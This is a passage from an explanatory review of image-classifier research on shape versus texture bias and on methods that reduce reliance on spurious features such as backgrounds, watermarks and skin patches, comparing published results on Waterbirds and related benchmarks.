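| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 11 to 46 but made the network slightly less robust. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, though it gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that the shift towards shape is a by-product. Styles taken from ordinary photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings.

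In the second stage of training, edge maps counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs, whereas repainted photographs counted in full. This difference can't explain the gap between two networks that both used repainted photographs in the second stage. The one that trained on edge maps first gave far more shape answers than the one that trained on repainted photographs throughout, 62 against 34, and was six points less accurate on damaged images. The pattern also held for 200 classes and for three other architectures.

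The experiment doesn't rule out that using some kinds of shape makes a network more robust. Training on edge maps encourages a network to use thin contours, which noise and blur easily disrupt. A network that recognised the arrangement of an object's parts might be more robust, but shape bias doesn't measure that ability.

### Comparing dozens of ResNet-50s

Another approach is to collect many existing networks and check whether those with more shape bias do better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They ran every test themselves with the same image processing, because published scores often come from slightly different procedures.

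On ordinary photographs, networks with more shape bias were less accurate, with no clear exceptions. On damaged photographs, shape bias didn't predict accuracy in any consistent way. It was moderately related to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and repainted images, as expected, since these lack the usual textures. One network trained on about 100 million extra images did better than the standard network on most tests, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

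Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite in 16 networks with different architectures and the same training settings, where the more accurate networks had more shape bias. The two results are compatible because better architectures may extract more shape information, while training methods that force a network to rely less on texture can deprive it of useful evidence. Neither correlation shows how raising a particular network's shape bias would affect its accuracy.

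Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32 ResNet-50s, including one baseline with standard training. They measured each network's preference on the conflict images and on REFINED-BIAS, their test with separate shape and texture images. The sensitivities below are averages of their figures for each group. The baseline scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture.

| Training method | Networks | Shift on conflict images | Shift on REFINED-BIAS | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
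|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or masking parts of images | 8 | towards texture | towards shape | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Distorting texture | 5 | towards shape | towards shape | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Conflicting cues with shape emphasised | 3 | not significant | towards shape | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Matching altered copies of an image | 3 | not significant | towards shape | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | towards shape | not significant | 0.54 | 0.53 |

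The third group includes the two mixed networks from the Stylized-ImageNet study. All three networks in the group had a higher shape bias than the baseline on the conflict images, so the older test shows a difference in the same direction as the newer one. With only three networks, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Adversarial training shows how misleading shape bias can be. The most extreme adversarially trained network had a shape bias of 74%, against 22% for the baseline, but it was worse than the baseline at recognising both shape (sensitivity 0.43) and texture (sensitivity 0.51).

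The likely explanation is that adversarial training works rather like blur. It makes tiny changes to the training images that mostly affect fine detail, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks trained this way hardly use fine detail. These networks would therefore fail to detect much of the texture in a conflict image and classify it by shape more often. The texture images in REFINED-BIAS contain patches of several sizes, so the networks should still detect some coarser patterns.

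Kim and colleagues present the table as evidence that their test is more reliable, because its results match what they expected of each method. This argument is weak in the case of adversarial training, because they had only assumed it would have no effect. The sensitivities are better evidence, since they show directly that the network with a 74% shape bias recognises fewer shapes.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more sensitive to both cues. Sensitivity is itself a measure of how well a network recognises pictures, so a generally better network should score higher on both, whether or not learning both cues made it more accurate. The group trained by mixing or masking images also used newer training recipes, some with up to 800 passes through the data. Long training can't fully explain the group's high scores, because one of its networks had only 100 passes and still scored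 0.74 for shape and 0.69 for texture.

Kim and colleagues compared convolutional architectures trained with the same method and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to shape but less sensitive to texture. A model can therefore be accurate without being highly sensitive to both.

### Training on both cues

Li and colleagues tested the value of both cues more directly. They combined pairs of training images by style transfer, to make pictures such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. The network then trained on these alongside ordinary photographs. Each combined picture had a label that gave credit for both cues:

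$$y = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

With γ = 0.8, the right answer for the lemon-textured chimpanzee is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Setting γ to 1 rewards only shape, and 0 rewards only texture. The images stay the same for every γ, so comparing different values avoids the problem with repainting, which changes the variety of images along with the cue.

| Network | Ordinary training | Twice as much training | Shape labels only | Both labels |
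|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Rewarding shape alone did not improve ImageNet accuracy, but rewarding both shape and texture improved it for all three networks. For ResNet-152, a fair estimate of the gain is 0.7 points over the 79.1% it reached with twice as much ordinary training, because the combined pictures also doubled the amount of training. Rewarding both cues also reduced its corruption error from 67.2 to 58.9.

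Part of this benefit may come from blending two images and their labels, since other training methods that do this improve accuracy without separating shape from texture. Li and colleagues found that adding their method to one of these, Mixup, still raised accuracy by 0.6 points, so blended labels probably don't account for the whole gain.

### When texture is the right evidence

The same experiment shows that a network trained on shape alone can miss useful texture cues. The network trained on shape labels classified a fur coat as a poncho, the one trained on texture labels classified it as an Egyptian cat, and the one trained on both classified it correctly. Li and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange without texture, or a lion from a tabby cat without shape.

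They tested ResNet-50 on four other collections. For the surfaces and materials, whose classes aren't in ImageNet, they retrained only the network's last layer.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Shape labels only | Texture labels only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 23.8% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| Cartoons, paintings and toys | 36.2% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| Close-ups of surfaces | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
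| Materials | 74.6% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 75.8% |

Training on both cues worked best for sketches and cartoons, though only slightly better than training on shape. For materials, training on texture was clearly best, so someone who wants to distinguish leather from fabric would probably do better with a network trained to rely on texture.

Satellite and medical images are similar cases, since many of the classifiers that Burgert and colleagues trained on them relied heavily on texture or colour. The colour distortion that helped with sketches could remove the evidence that a classifier of stained tissue needs. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise warn that there is no clear reason to expect a preference for shape to help detect melanoma, a skin cancer.

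Whether reliance on texture is a fault therefore depends on how the texture is linked to the class and whether that link will hold where people use the classifier. Stripes are good evidence of a zebra in a sharp photograph, but a classifier that needs them will fail when the zebra is distant or blurred. The remedy is to teach it the outline as well, without making it ignore the stripes. Noise from a particular medical scanner is less reliable evidence of a disease, because the link between them can disappear when the hospital buys another machine.

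A shape-bias score doesn't distinguish these cases. A better test is to change the texture in the ways it will vary in use, for example by adding images from a second scanner, and measure how much accuracy drops. Blurring or repainting all the training images to reduce scanner noise also weakens every other fine pattern, including any that are signs of disease. Removing only the noise requires someone to identify it first.

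## How are training images changed once an unwanted feature has a name?

People can delete training images that contain the unwanted feature, give extra weight to images that break its link with a class, or generate new images that break the link. In a standard test with birds on the wrong backgrounds, generated images helped most when the training set had no such birds. When it had even a few, methods that don't name the feature did almost as well. Correcting for one spurious feature can make a classifier rely more on another.

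### Deleting, reweighting and adding images

Suppose a training set has 100 waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 95 of them on land. A classifier could ignore the birds, go by the background alone and get 190 of the 200 images right. The possible remedies change the counts as follows:

| Remedy | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Different images |
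|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 200 |
| Delete until all groups are equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Delete every image with water | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Count each rare image 19 times | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 200 |
| Add 90 images to each rare group | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 380 |

Suppose a training set has 100 waterbirds, 95 of them shown on water, and 100 landbirds, 95 of them shown on land. Deleting images until all four groups are the same size removes the link between bird and background but discards 90% of the images. In the real Waterbirds collection, whose smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land, it would leave 224 of 4,795. Deleting every image with water discards fewer, but "landbird" is then the right answer 95% of the time, and the classifier never learns to ignore water. Reweighting keeps every image, but the classifier still trains on only five different waterbirds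 on land and may memorise them. Adding images until the groups are equal avoids this, provided that someone can find or generate 180 suitable ones.

Researchers usually compare the results by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate on the invented set, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

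Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training. After each step, it updates the weight $q_g$ of every group:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here $L_g$ is the network's current error on group *g*, and η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their errors are 0.2 and 2.0, and η is 0.01. If the errors stayed the same for 100 steps, the second group would end up with six times the weight of the first.

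Another method retrains only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first tested whether a network that relies on the background learns anything about the birds. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with a weaker or stronger link between bird and background, then tested it on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

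| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases, but in the last two they gave the background too much weight. They had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Experiments with simple artificial images gave similar results without pretraining, unless the spurious feature was both perfectly reliable and much simpler than the real one.

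Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the rest of the network fixed and retrain the last layer on a small set of images, with equal numbers from each group. In the invented classifier that sorts elephants from cats, this would change the weights 3, 2 and 0 but leave the three neurons unchanged. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), researchers usually take the small set from half of the validation images and use the other half, with group labels, to choose the best version of the model.

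Retraining the last layer works less well when one neuron responds to both the real feature and the spurious one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found such neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To balance the groups, they pasted patches into some malignant validation and test images.

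| Test images | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network found more cancers but misjudged more benign lesions, and its overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which in effect switched off most of the neurons and didn't require the captions that MILAN's users needed. Yet some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The retrained network also did much better on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, so the patch probably still affected its predictions. It may have learned to detect traces of the pasting, since every malignant image with a patch had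 been edited.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining don't require a name for the feature, but someone has to notice it and then sort at least some of the images by background or by patch.

### Filtering skin images by concept

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, looked for the same coloured patches by describing images in words. Their method trains a vision-language model to write more distinctive descriptions:

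1. The model writes 16 descriptions of an image.
2. CLIP scores how well each description fits that image compared with other images.
3. The model trains to favour the higher-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times.

The score for a description *c* of an image *x* is

$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(c,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,\text{sim}(c,x')/\tau}}$$

where "sim" is CLIP's similarity, τ is 0.07, and the sum covers all the images in a batch. In a batch of two, a description with a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.23 to the other would get a fraction of 0.73. "Skin lesion" would fit both images equally and get 0.5.

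The model was trained only on unlabelled pictures of plants and animals. When Xiang and colleagues gave it skin images, it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker", although it had been given no information about the patches. They grouped similar phrases, chose the ten groups that best indicated a patch, and flagged the 6,463 training images that matched any of them most strongly. Of the flagged images, 95.5% had a patch, and the flagged set included 83.4% of all the images with patches. Xiang and colleagues then deleted the flagged images and retrained a linear classifier.

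To measure the effect, they inserted a patch into malignant test images that the classifier had got right, and counted how many it then got wrong. The deletion lowered this error rate from 74.9% to 59.9%, so most of the problem remained.

This is probably because a patch was still a perfect sign of a benign lesion in the remaining training images. At 95.5% precision, about 6,170 of the deleted images had patches, so roughly 1,200 images with patches stayed in the training set, all showing benign lesions. Even with a flawless filter, the training set would have had no malignant lesions with patches, so the classifier could not have learned that patches are irrelevant.

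The concepts also contributed less than the result suggests. To choose the ten groups of phrases, Xiang and colleagues used labels showing which images came from a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. Anyone with those labels could have deleted those images directly. A person reading the list could probably have picked out "green circular patch" without any labels, but the experiment didn't test this.

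### Giving the birds new backgrounds

ALIA, an early system for adding images, used language to decide which images to make. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) used one model to caption the training images and GPT-4 to condense the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "in a bamboo forest with a green background". An image generator then edited the training images to match each setting.

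Two filters removed bad edits. One used CLIP to discard images that no longer showed a bird. The other discarded any edit that a classifier trained on the original images labelled with high confidence, because a correct label meant the edit had probably changed too little and a wrong one meant it had probably spoiled the bird. This second filter is risky when the classifier relies on the background. Such a classifier would confidently label a well-edited waterbird in a forest "landbird", and the filter would discard the kind of image that the training set lacked.

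ALIA reached about 71% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. This was seven points better than other ways of altering or generating images, but well below the best methods of the time. Dunlap and colleagues later found a bug in their code for saving models. In the new runs, traditional image alterations beat ALIA on a collection of 200 bird species.

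*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces AutoBackSwap, which reuses backgrounds from the training set. People mark which squares of a grid contain the bird in 287 images, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest. A second network fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background. During training, a program picks a random class for each bird, then a random image from that class, and pastes the bird onto that image's background. In the invented data set, this would put half of the waterbirds on water and half on land, even if all 100 had started on water.

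The quality of the filling matters little, since using the background's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too few squares lowered accuracy much more, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the background. Pasting can also produce implausible scenes. The method can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object, such as a person's gender when the classifier has to identify hair colour.

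In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generated new backgrounds from written prompts. A program outlines the bird, and an image generator paints four scenes around it: an ocean, a lake, a rocky mountain and a forest floor. The invented set has 95 waterbirds on water and 5 on land. If each bird got two water scenes and two land scenes, there would be 295 waterbirds on water and 205 on land, counting the originals, and the share on water would fall from 95% to 59%.

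The network first learns to produce similar outputs for pictures of the same bird in different scenes. It then trains with Group DRO. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds in the two studies:

| Method | Yadav and colleagues | Roder and Schweighofer, with rare groups | Roder and Schweighofer, without rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
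| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Backgrounds from prompts | 92.5% | – | – |
| AutoBackSwap | – | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO's two scores differ by nine points when rare groups are present. Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, which probably explains part of the gap.

When the training set included rare groups, backgrounds from prompts scored only 0.2 points higher than last-layer retraining, less than the variation between runs. The pictures alone didn't help, since worst-group accuracy fell to 89.6%, below plain Group DRO, when Yadav and colleagues skipped the stage that matches pictures of the same bird. The method had a clearer lead on photographs of cats and dogs in unfamiliar settings, with 81.7% against 72.8% for last-layer retraining, though that test had only 460 images.

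Without rare groups in the training data, Group DRO can't give them extra weight, and last-layer retraining has no balanced images to use. AutoBackSwap lost almost no accuracy without these groups. The next-best method, an older one that also cuts out the object, scored 79.1% even with exact outlines for every training image. But on the easiest version of Spawrious, a test with generated pictures of four dog breeds, AutoBackSwap scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training.

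### Letting a teacher screen the changes

Counterfactual images can both expose a spurious feature and supply the missing training images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) change an image until the classifier switches to another label, then ask a teacher whether the property that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, they add the new image to the training set with its original label. For example, a classifier that relies on the background might switch from "waterbird" to "landbird" when the program paints a forest behind a duck. The teacher would see that the bird is still a duck and add the picture as a waterbird on land.

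The teacher needs to recognize a waterbird but doesn't need to name the background, or even suspect that the model relies on it. The teacher can be a person, a program that checks whether the change falls inside a marked region, or another network.

To test whether the teacher's judgement mattered, Bender and colleagues used simple pictures of a square on a background, where only the square's brightness determined the class. The human, program and network teachers all improved the classifier. A teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced it to guessing. That teacher often added images with their old labels even when the square had changed, so the classifier learned from wrong labels.

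The main results are averages over the four groups, so they aren't comparable with worst-group accuracy. A classifier that got three groups entirely right and one entirely wrong would average 75%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

| Task and spurious feature | Original | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Screened counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
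| Smile; copyright tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle; size | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly, so the table shows what a very good teacher can achieve, and a person might do less well. The results also depend on the program that changes the images. With two alternatives, accuracy on the cancer task fell below the original 55.3%.

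### What does the name itself add?

For Waterbirds, naming the unwanted feature adds little once someone has a small balanced set of images. Last-layer retraining needs only the group labels, and it scored within a point of the method that uses written prompts. Someone using AutoBackSwap must know that the background is irrelevant, but not that the backgrounds are water and land.

A name is more useful for getting the labels or images that these methods require. An image generator needs words to create a scene that no training image contains. A name such as B2T's "forest" also lets people search the images for the feature and judge whether it should count as evidence, as with the metal token in the chest X-rays.

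Naming the feature in an instruction can sometimes replace training. Roder and Schweighofer told a version of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, to ignore the background. With this instruction and no training on Waterbirds, the model reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%, much higher than without the instruction but lower than ordinary training achieved when the rare groups were present.

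### When another spurious feature takes over

Photographs usually contain several spurious features, and labeling one doesn't remove the others. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures with two spurious features. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier loses when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

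| Method | Labels used in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Deleting until groups are equal | background | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Deleting until groups are equal | object | 60.2 | none | 62.4 |
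| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Every method that used labels only for the background made the classifier rely more on the object, because the object is the easiest cue left once the background stops predicting the class. This side effect was largest for deletion and smallest for last-layer retraining.

Labels for both features help, but the rarest combination makes up only 0.25% of each class. Deleting images until all groups are the same size leaves only 1% of them, and overall accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Li and colleagues instead made altered images for each known feature and trained a separate last layer on each kind. This reduced the accuracy losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but someone must already know about both features to use the method.

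They looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding such a watermark to every validation image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on repainted photographs, like those in Stylized-ImageNet, reduced reliance on texture, but adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. The experiment with cars is much stronger evidence of the effect.

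Generated images can introduce another spurious feature. Suppose 90 generated waterbirds on land and 90 generated landbirds on water are added to the invented set. A network that could detect traces of the generator could label real images by their background and generated images by the opposite of their background. It would get 370 of the 380 images right without using any feature of the birds. AutoBackSwap and the method with written prompts both make this shortcut much less useful by also generating birds on matching backgrounds.

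Dunlap and colleagues had a simpler problem with photographs from wildlife cameras. Many had timestamps or watermarks, which images generated from text usually lacked, so the researchers cropped the top and bottom of every picture. On the collection of 200 bird species, adding ALIA's images raised accuracy until there were about 1,000 of them, a fifth of the number of original images, and then accuracy began to fall. Adding images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost from the start.

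Acting on a wrong name can remove good images without fixing the problem. Suppose a naming program names a neuron "duck" when it actually responds to water, because ducks stand out in its top-activating images. If ducks make up 60% of the waterbirds on each background in the invented set, deleting every duck removes 57 waterbirds on water and three on land. Of the 40 waterbirds left, 38 are on water, which is still 95%. Recounting the groups would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had labelled the backgrounds.
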